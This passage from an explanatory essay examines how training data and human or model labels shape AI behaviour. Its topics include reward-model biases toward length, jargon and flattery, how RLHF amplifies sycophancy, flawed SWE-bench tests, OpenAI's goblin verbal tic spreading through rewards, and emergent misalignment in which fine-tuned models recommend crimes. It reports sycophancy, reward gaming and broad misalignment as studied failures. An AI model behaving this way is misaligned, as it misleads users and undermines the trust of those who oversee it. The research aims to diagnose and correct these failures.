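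Dearnaley wanted the training data to include people's faults, because a model trained only on text about saintly people would badly misunderstand its users. People in his corpus lie and cheat as they do in life, but an AI narrator comments whenever they do. Special markers enclose every passage in which an AI speaks or acts. When the finished model is in use, the software starts its output inside an AI passage and cuts it off if it begins to leave that passage. The model can then predict selfish behaviour but never produce it in its own voice.

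He estimated that a model of roughly human ability would need about a quadrillion tokens, or ten billion books. At $10,000 a book, human authors would cost $100 trillion. He proposed instead that models write two and a half times as much text as the corpus needs, then read through it repeatedly to grade, edit and cross-check it. At mid-2024 prices, this would cost around $40 billion, compared with perhaps $100 billion for the training run itself.

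People would decide what good conduct means in awkward cases, and might write a small set of ideal examples, perhaps 0.01% of the whole. Even that is a million books, or $10 billion at the same rate. Dearnaley suggested hiring authors and journalists to write and argue over the set, since they're practised at finding cases where a moral rule causes trouble. He also pointed out that human judgement is better used to review training data than to review a capable model already at work, because a finished text can't change its behaviour to get past a reviewer, and the reviewer can always go back and try again.

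### Errors that every copy shares

The main objection to Dearnaley's proposal rests on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues, on much the same grounds as the human simulator argument, that a model which learns perfectly from human feedback will also learn people's predictable errors. A critic of the proposal applied this to synthetic data, arguing that people will make systematic errors when they design a corpus, with or without a model's help, and that every copy of a model trained on that corpus will have the same errors.

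This matters because Dearnaley hoped to let copies check one another. If a model behaves well 99% of the time and three copies vote, the vote goes wrong only when at least two fail on the same question. If failures are independent, that happens about 0.03% of the time. But if half of the failures come from a flaw in the corpus that affects all three copies on the same question, the vote goes wrong about 0.51% of the time, roughly 17 times as often. Adding more copies can't bring that rate below 0.5%.

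Dearnaley accepted the point and added shared errors to his list of ways the cross-checks could fail. He replied, correctly, that the same problem affects every method that uses human feedback. He also argued that the first model only has to be well-meaning enough to want a better successor and capable enough to help build one, for instance by re-editing the corpus. The critic doubted this, because a model that learned a mistake as the truth is unlikely to find it. Both may be right about different mistakes. A model could notice contradictions in its corpus about when to keep a secret, but it would have no particular reason to question an assumption that appears throughout the corpus.

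Another critic objected that most of the difficulty had just moved, because somebody still has to define good behaviour clearly enough for a model to produce a vast number of examples of it in unforeseen situations. Dearnaley conceded that this was the hard part.

No one has built such a corpus, so the argument remains untested at that scale. But sharing data is already normal in post-training. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote answers for Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3, so Olmo 3 can inherit their habits. *Alignment Pretraining* then trained its own models on Dolci's demonstrations and preference pairs, so they can inherit the same habits. The text a model writes can also pass on traits that no reader can see in it. Two models from different developers may therefore agree on an answer because both learned from a third.

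### Whether model labels remove human bias

*Synthetic Data* offers a rule of thumb: human preference data has high noise and low bias, and synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. A standard formula shows what follows if the rule is right. When somebody estimates a quantity by averaging several labels,

expected squared error = bias² + noise² / number of labels

Suppose annotators' scores for some quality are off by 0.1 on average and scatter by 1.0, while a judge model's scores are off by 0.3 on average and scatter by only 0.3. With one label from each, the model's mean squared error is far lower (0.18 against 1.01). Averaging more labels reduces the scatter but not the bias, so the model's error is still 0.09 after a million labels, while the average of 13 human labels already has a lower error. A developer who tests a judge model on single examples will therefore notice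 its low scatter but miss the bias that remains in its average.

Some of the evidence is less favorable to annotators than the rule is. Wen and colleagues' annotators approved most of the trained model's wrong answers on the reading task, which is clearly a bias. A developer needs to know whether annotators or models are more biased on each feature.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery of the user's opinions. To get pairs of answers that differed in one feature and little else, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version back to normal, so that both answers had been through the same kind of rewriting. For each feature, three annotators judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The researchers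 compared these preferences with the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. They preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs. The judge models chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

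The reward models had learned from a public collection of preference pairs, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked there for the cause. In 2,500 of the pairs, they counted how often the label favoured the answer with a given feature when only one of the two had it. The rate was 54.4% for jargon and 65.5% for lists. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 54.4% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of just 0.18.

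Even a gap that small can decide between two otherwise equal answers. If jargon adds 0.18 to the score, the answer with jargon always scores higher, so a slight preference in the labels becomes a fixed rule. Across all five features, the correlation with the reward models' choices was +0.36, but people mildly disliked the same features, with a correlation of −0.12.

The training labels don't fully explain why reward models and people disagree. The reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much. Vagueness produced some of the worst disagreements, yet the labels showed no comparable lean towards it. The collection also includes pairs that models wrote or labelled, so even the labels' lean towards jargon may not have started with people.

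The comparison may also make annotators look better than they are. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people noticed the jargon because it was the only difference between the two answers. An annotator comparing two ordinary answers, which differ in many ways, might miss it. The people in this test were also more alert to jargon than the labels in the training data would suggest. Still, the experiment shows that a model trained on preference labels can end up with stronger biases than people have, so replacing annotators with such a model doesn't remove bias from the data.

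Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to fix the reward models. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and trained the models on the result, so the answer with the feature always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had already rated flattery lower than people did and the training widened that gap. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

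The repair supports a modest version of the view that models should do the labelling. People had to name the five faults and state the right preference before a model could write thousands of examples to correct them, so the repair wouldn't have helped with a fault that nobody had named.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault of that kind. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation, and researchers began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's answers and asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but both words were still rare enough that nobody was alarmed.

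Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one option, Nerdy, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

The instructions for Nerdy called for playful language and delight in the strangeness of the world, which explains some of the references to creatures. To find the other causes, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers with and without creatures that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a goblin or a gremlin, which nobody had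 intended.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also learned to mention goblins without them. As these mentions became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions.

Reusing the model's own writing probably made this worse. Developers often take answers from reinforcement learning and use them as demonstrations for later training. If some of the highly rated answers mention goblins, the demonstrations will too, and the next model will mention them more readily even without a reward for doing so. When OpenAI searched the demonstrations for GPT-5.5, it found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

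OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. Mentions of them dropped in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins.

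OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy scores came from a judge model or from a reward model fitted to human preferences, so the case can't show which kind of label is worse. It is better evidence of how a labeling error can spread. A small error in one reward, for a personality that few people used, reached the demonstrations for a later model, and by then removing the reward was not enough to fix the problem.

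People took months to notice the goblins, and they did so by using the models. An annotator would have had no reason to reject a single answer that mentioned a goblin, since one mention is harmless and even charming. The repair was unusually easy because a program can search for the word "goblin". Flattery spreads the same way, but no particular word identifies it.

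## Would better annotators remove the bias?

How much better annotators would help depends on where the bias comes from. Hiring people who know more can remove bias that comes from ignorance. Specialists who can check 90% of their answer pairs instead of 30% would mostly reward correct answers, and supporters of expert annotation count on this. But annotators can also choose a friendlier answer over one they know is right, or give a verdict they would have reversed if the question had been worded differently. Specialist knowledge does little to prevent either.

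### Flaws that experts miss

Experts' mistakes are easier to count in test sets than in training data, because most developers keep their training data private. Test sets measure models rather than train them, but people build both in a similar way, checking that each task makes sense and that its answer key accepts correct solutions.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. The model is given a bug report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. To build the benchmark, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older version, three engineers to a problem, and kept 500. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in early 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, at least 59.4% of which had serious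 flaws in their tests or descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests checked for a detail that the description didn't require. One test imported a function called get_annotation, so a program that fixed the bug but gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that the description didn't ask for. One description asked for a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had made three repairs. If a developer used the get_annotation test as a verifiable reward, training would favour attempts that happened to guess the name.

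The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Models are more likely to fail a broken problem than a sound one, so this sample probably has a higher share of flawed problems than the whole set. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16% of the 500. The true share is probably higher than 16%, since the other 362 problems may have flaws that don't stop a model from passing, such as tests that accept an incomplete fix.

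Even 16% is a lot after three expert reviews. If half of the original problems were flawed, each engineer independently caught 70% of the flaws, and one objection was enough to exclude a problem, fewer than 3% of the surviving problems would be flawed. Either the engineers caught far fewer than 70% (a rate of about 42% would produce the observed share), or they tended to miss the same flaws. The second explanation is easy to believe, because all three engineers worked from the same description and tests, and a missing function name is hard to notice until a correct program fails for lacking it.

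The auditors who found the flaws were experienced software engineers, like the annotators, so they didn't succeed by knowing more about programming. They had a list of problems on which a strong model kept failing. They also had more people on each problem, at least six, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The makers of SWE-bench Pro drew its tasks automatically from the histories of software projects, so the audit is weaker evidence about what experts overlook, but better evidence about tools. An automatic filter read each task together with models' attempts at it and flagged 286 tasks. Agents that could run the code then investigated these, and a researcher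 made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Engineers, working five to a task, put the number of broken tasks at 249. They found tests that check too little in 9.4% of the whole set, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The tools made a large review practical, but the engineers still found problems that the agents missed.

This work still requires expertise, since someone who can't program could not have judged the tests. But three expert reviews missed many flaws in SWE-bench Verified, and engineers with no extra qualifications found them once they had more time and a record of where models failed.

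### A taste for length, confidence and agreement

Annotators can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is right, and the most familiar of these is length. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained small reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preference pairs, and found a correlation of 0.16 between an answer's length and its score. That is modest, and some longer answers deserve a higher score. But the correlation rose to 0.22 when Wu reversed 10% of the labels at random, and to 0.29 with 30% reversed. Random mistakes seem to make a reward model rely more on length as the labels become a poorer guide to quality, although they don't create the preference for length themselves.

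It is harder to tell whether annotators favour confident answers out of taste or ignorance. Wen and colleagues' models misled annotators who were short of time, and a person who can't check a claim may reasonably treat confidence as a clue that it is true. More knowledge or time should reduce that kind of error, but it would not help if annotators simply dislike reading "probably" and "it depends".

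Annotators' best-studied preference is for answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues traced part of models' sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken beliefs, to this preference. They found in existing human preference data that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

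Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes a trained model more sycophantic than the model it started from. They consider a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief. Some possible answers agree with the user and others correct the mistake. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, let p be the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing one. The bias is

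B = average of ln(p / (1 − p))

where the average runs over all such pairs, weighted by how often the starting model would write each answer. If annotators are indifferent on every pair, B is 0. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits their choices, B is also the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. When B is positive, even light training against the reward model makes agreement more common.

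Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and 55% of annotators prefer the agreeing answer. B is then ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. In the ideal solution, the trained model agrees 23% of the time with β at 1, and 65% of the time with β at 0.1. If 45% of annotators preferred the agreeing answer, B would be −0.20, and with β at 0.1 the model would agree only 3% of the time. A small change in annotators' preferences can therefore determine whether training makes the model agree with false beliefs more or less often.

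Training increases agreement when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. A majority for agreement doesn't guarantee this, because a few strong dislikes can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose there are ten equally common ways of agreeing with the user and one way of correcting them. Annotators prefer nine of the agreeing answers to the correction by 55 to 45, but the tenth is so fawning that only 5% prefer it. B is then −0.11, and very light training makes agreement slightly rarer. Stronger training makes agreement more common, because the model can drop the fawning answer and keep the other nine. With β at 0.1, agreement rises from 20% to 63%.

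The result also depends on the starting model. If the model almost never gives answers that agree with a particular false belief, training has few such answers to amplify. A model that is confident of a fact is therefore at less risk than one that is uncertain.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement over correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and scored them with the reward models. On about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The experiment supports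 the link between reward and behaviour, but it doesn't measure annotators directly, and the reward models favoured correction on most prompts.

Whether more knowledgeable annotators would reduce the bias depends on why annotators reward agreement. Some may share the user's misconception, which an expert would be less likely to do. Others may know that the user is wrong but find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sharing the user's mistake matters most when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, because that person is judging whether the model should have agreed with them. If so, developers could reduce the bias by having someone else label the answers. The conjecture is untested, but a developer could test it cheaply by having the prompt writers and a second group label the same pairs of answers.

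Balancing the opinions in the prompts would not remove the bias toward agreement. An annotator who rewards agreement may reward it both for a user who thinks climate change is a hoax and for one who thinks it will end all life by 2030. The dataset would cover both sides, but the reward model would still learn to score responses higher when they agree with the user.

### Judgements made up on the spot

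Sometimes an annotator has no settled preference to report. Survey researchers have known about this problem since 1964, when Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart seemed to answer at random. People without a settled view may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same thing happens when developers collect human feedback, especially on questions of value such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. They accept that annotators often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

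They searched two public datasets for people who had scored similar material more than once, and counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. In PRISM, a collection of scores for chatbot answers, 20% of the comparable pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% were.

Some PRISM annotators scored identical text differently on different occasions. One person gave the same short chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 such inconsistencies and judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of them. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a view from whatever came to mind. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The classification involves judgement,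 so the exact split matters less than the repeated changes in score.

Wording affected some annotators' scores in PluriHarms. One annotator gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to much the same request in different technical language. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points. Three pairs are too few to give a reliable rate for other subjects.

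More labels would average out such inconsistencies if they were random, but in PluriHarms they were linked to how harmful annotators rated the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The annotators rated prompts, not preference pairs, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the same filter would improve a reward model. The link may also be partly an artifact of the rating scale, because an annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency may therefore select people with strict views rather than better-formed ones.

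Hiring different annotators looks unlikely to help. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural information about the annotators did little to explain which of them were inconsistent. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies either, since they remained among people who passed attention checks. Changing the questions may do more. Developers can repeat a few items, reword others, and let annotators say they have no opinion. In surveys, adding a "don't know" option dramatically changes the distribution of answers. These measures let developers find and discard weak judgements, but they can't create preferences that annotators don't have.

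Asking annotators to explain their choices may also be a weaker safeguard than it appears. Wu recruited 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers, 20 pairs each. After four of the choices, Wu showed each person the answer they had rejected, labeled as their selection, and asked them to justify it. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none of theirs. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness, and had earlier found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

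One participant chose an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised that answer as specific and accurate, citing its claim about how bright Lucifer is in the sky.

The swaps came after the choices, so they don't show the original labels were wrong. Participants also couldn't see the two answers side by side on the second page, and some may have noticed the swap without objecting. About 40% showed some sign of noticing, including in a questionnaire afterwards. The experiment is most useful as evidence that an annotator's explanation doesn't prove she had good reasons, since she may write a fluent defence of whichever answer is in front of her.

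Replacing a human annotator with a judge model would not necessarily help. Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the other answer. Nine of them accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, far less often than people did. But some of the models had relied on the reasoning in their earlier replies. When the earlier reply contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When told that the other answer was much better and asked to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time.

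Developers may not notice unstable labels in their usual checks. In the experiment with reversed labels, Wu measured how often a reward model ranked a test pair correctly and how large a gap it put between the two answers' scores. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Reversing 16% halved its average gap, while a larger model's gap halved at 33%. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that the reward model found closest nearly destroyed the signal, but reversing them on the 30% it found clearest left the signal largely intact. One would also expect annotators' judgements to be least stable on close pairs.

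Working conditions might shift judgements in a shared direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that comfort and validate the user at once, before offering any advice. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, then

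new share of votes = old share + f × δ

If 20% of labels come from strained annotators and δ is 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in favor of the comforting answer. The reward gap is only 0.12, but with β at 0.1 it would multiply the odds of that answer by about 3.3. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not change the shift.

Nobody has tested this proposal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their numbers for illustration, and the documented cases of strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people read violent and abusive material for long periods. The most direct of the proposal's five predictions is that an annotator's preference for validating answers grows with her exposure to distressing content. Testing it would require records of individual annotators' work, which only the companies have. If the proposal is right, breaks and a different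 mix of tasks would help, but expertise would offer no obvious protection, since a doctor who labels data after a week of hospital night shifts may be under more strain than a student.

### Whom developers hire

Recruitment matters most where annotators from different backgrounds have different but stable views. InstructGPT's screening test, for example, favoured people who already agreed with the researchers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite two studies of the wider problem. Sap and colleagues found that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which texts they label toxic. Santy and colleagues found that datasets and models matched the judgements of Western, white, college-educated and younger people more closely than those of other groups.

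For PRISM, published in 2024, Kirk and colleagues sought a wider range of participants and recruited about 1,500 people from 75 countries. A broader sample can reveal differences that a uniform group would hide, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each group. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one. If the first group supplies 80% of the labels, the blunt answer wins 52% of the votes. If the groups supply equal numbers of labels, it wins 40%. Training would push the model towards bluntness in the first case and tact in the second. The result depends on how many labels the developer buys from each group, and no amount of expertise would show which result is unbiased.

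The number of annotators can also give a false impression of breadth. Many work through the same few companies, in the same regions and under the same instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula for clustered samples:

effective number = actual number / (1 + (cluster size − 1) × correlation within clusters)

If a thousand annotators fall into clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, their average is about as precise as that of 48 independent people. No one has measured the real correlation among annotators of preference data, but even a small one matters when the clusters are large.

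Some disagreements between annotators look like differences of taste but come from unclear instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each may answer consistently, so repeating questions would not reveal the misunderstanding, and hiring a more varied group would add to it. The developer needs to find out how annotators read the word and then write clearer instructions.

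The same remedy can therefore be decisive for one cause and useless for another:

| Cause | More knowledge | More time | Better tools | Different hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators can't check the answer | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, if it brings in specialists |
| Experts overlook a flaw | Little | Probably | Yes, especially records of failed attempts | Little |
| Annotators like agreement | Only if they share the user's mistake | Unlikely | Unclear | Perhaps, if someone else labels the prompt-writer's answers |
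| Annotators have no settled view | Unlikely | Unclear | Repeated and reworded questions can detect it | Unlikely |
| Strain (untested) | Unlikely | Yes, if it means rest | Unclear | Little |
| Annotators come from a narrow group | No | No | No | Yes, but someone must choose the mix |

### Correcting the bias afterwards

Developers can correct the reward without changing the labels. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for every answer that agrees with a false belief and leaving the rest of the reward unchanged. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example where 55% of annotators preferred the agreeing answer, this penalty would be 0.20, the size of the bias, and the model would agree 20% of the time after training, as it did before.

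They proved this result but did not train a model with the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement, even when it is only implied, and a way to tell that the user is wrong. On questions nobody can check, the correction is therefore limited by the same lack of knowledge that limited the annotators.

Length is much easier to detect, since a program can count it, but removing a preference for length can have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against one of the Skywork reward models, with a charge for every token:

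corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They trained four copies of the model at each of three values of λ: 0, 4 and 8. As intended, average length fell, from 204 tokens at λ = 0 to 170 at λ = 8, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

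Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When developers stop a model from earning reward through one habit, training pushes it towards another that the reward model also scores highly. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the answers sound more certain. However, accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, and results from a single small model can't establish how common the problem is. Short answers might also be less accurate for reasons unrelated to confidence.

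A penalty on length might also favour answers that side with the user. Lamparth's group examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who described a conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt. However, the trained Llama model showed no significant change in sycophancy.

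Ordinary tests of a reward model may not show whether a correction worked. They use a fixed collection of answers, but training leads the model to write new ones, on which the corrected reward may behave differently. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can produce identical results on the fixed collection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, the same corrected reward succeeds with one starting model and fails with another.

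They also re-examined a published method for removing length bias. Across a standard set of prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, though, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On school mathematics, all five reward models in the test favoured longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models, and none reported enough to rule out substitution.

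They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model, or at least to choose among many of a model's answers, and then measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy together. Developers should repeat this with at least two different starting models. The same test would be useful when annotators change, since experts who remove one bias from the labels may leave others that the model can learn to exploit. The test can only find habits that somebody has thought to measure. OpenAI's reward for a playful style would have passed unless the test had measured how often the model mentioned goblins.

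## Does reading a dataset show what a model will learn from it?

Reading the training data might reveal habits a model will learn, even ones that nobody has thought to measure. Most proposals for curating data assume that a person can tell what a model will learn from an example by reading it. People who favour small datasets want to read every example, and even developers who leave the writing and labelling to models read enough of the results to design their filters.

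Reading a dataset may not show what a model will learn from it, even if the reader is careful and knows the subject. Each example may be acceptable even though the dataset as a whole is biased. A model may also learn a much broader lesson from the examples than a person would expect, and the text may carry a signal unrelated to its meaning.

### Preferences that appear only in bulk

In Community Alignment, a public collection of preference pairs, annotators chose answers that emphasised sustainability about 34 percentage points less often. Sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. If someone asks for a cheap hotel near an airport and one answer dwells on eco-friendly travel, an annotator is right to prefer the other, and someone inspecting the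 data would approve the label. But a reward model trained on many such labels may give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, even when the user has asked about it.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found this pattern without specifying in advance what to look for. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then broke down the difference with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a fixed set of components, called features, but can use only a few of them at a time. Theirs had 32 features and used about four for each pair. This restriction encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable difference, such as the use of emojis.

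A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match. They then estimate how each remaining feature affects the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × feature + c × difference in length)))

The method fits the numbers a, b and c to the data, and b measures the strength of the preference. The length term keeps the method from attributing votes to a feature when the answer would have won them anyway for being longer.

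Researchers more often use sparse autoencoders to read a model's internal state. Movva and colleagues applied them to embeddings of the text, so their features describe how the answers differ, not how a particular model would represent the difference.

Finding the features doesn't require labels, so a developer can check which preferences a set of answers can reveal before paying annotators to compare them. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone, style and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and differed more in substance. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, the annotators' choices can't show whether they prefer secular or traditional views,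 however many annotators there are.

Across seven datasets, the labels often contradicted one another. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and on LMArena (the public voting site earlier called Chatbot Arena) but hurt it in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF annotators preferred the model to deflect unethical requests, whereas LMArena voters' strongest preference was against refusals, which lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points. In the clearest cases, the refusal was the correct response to a toxic request and the winning answer was often unsafe. Someone reading one of those pairs could have seen that the label was bad, but not that it was part of the strongest pattern in the dataset.

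Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the right answer to only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing would score 25%. After the swap it scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other parts of the test. That is a large gain from relabelling so few pairs, but the score is still poor, and the researchers tested the reward model rather than a chatbot trained with it. The swap also replaced the voters' judgement with the researchers', which is easier to defend for illegal requests than for matters of taste.

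The features don't capture everything in the labels. Predictions based on the features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some of the remaining third may come from preferences that the method can't yet describe, and a model could learn those too.

### Lessons that spread beyond the examples

A model can also learn something that isn't in any of its examples. Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The trained model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

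Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each field and answered them in three ways: correctly, with obvious errors and with subtle errors. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions designed to bring out misaligned behaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. The researchers checked a sample of high-scoring answers by hand. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and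 counterfeiting.

Copies trained on correct answers to the same questions did not become misaligned, so the errors caused the change, not the topics or the extra training. Subtle errors, which a reader could easily miss, led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This may be partly because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent.

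A mechanic reading the dataset could still reject the wrong advice about cars. But she would expect a model trained on it to give bad advice about cars, not to recommend bank robbery, so she might let a few doubtful answers through because the risk seemed small. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the amount of misalignment depended on the share of incorrect ones.

With reinforcement learning, there may be no bad answers to read before training. When Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a judge model that rewarded inaccurate answers, o3-mini also became broadly misaligned. It produced the bad answers itself during training, so someone inspecting the data beforehand could have read the questions and the judge model's instructions, but not the answers.

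The researchers explain the effect by comparing GPT-4o's internal state before and after the training. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify about 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the trained models suppressed them. On this account, GPT-4o had already learned to represent malicious characters during pretraining, and the narrow training made it more likely to write like one. A curator would then have to check whether the answers in a dataset are correct and also ask what sort of character would give them.

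*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a different explanation, that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

When models were trained on natural data produced by people, Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of the persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on instructions and responses that a model had derived from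 the same content did.

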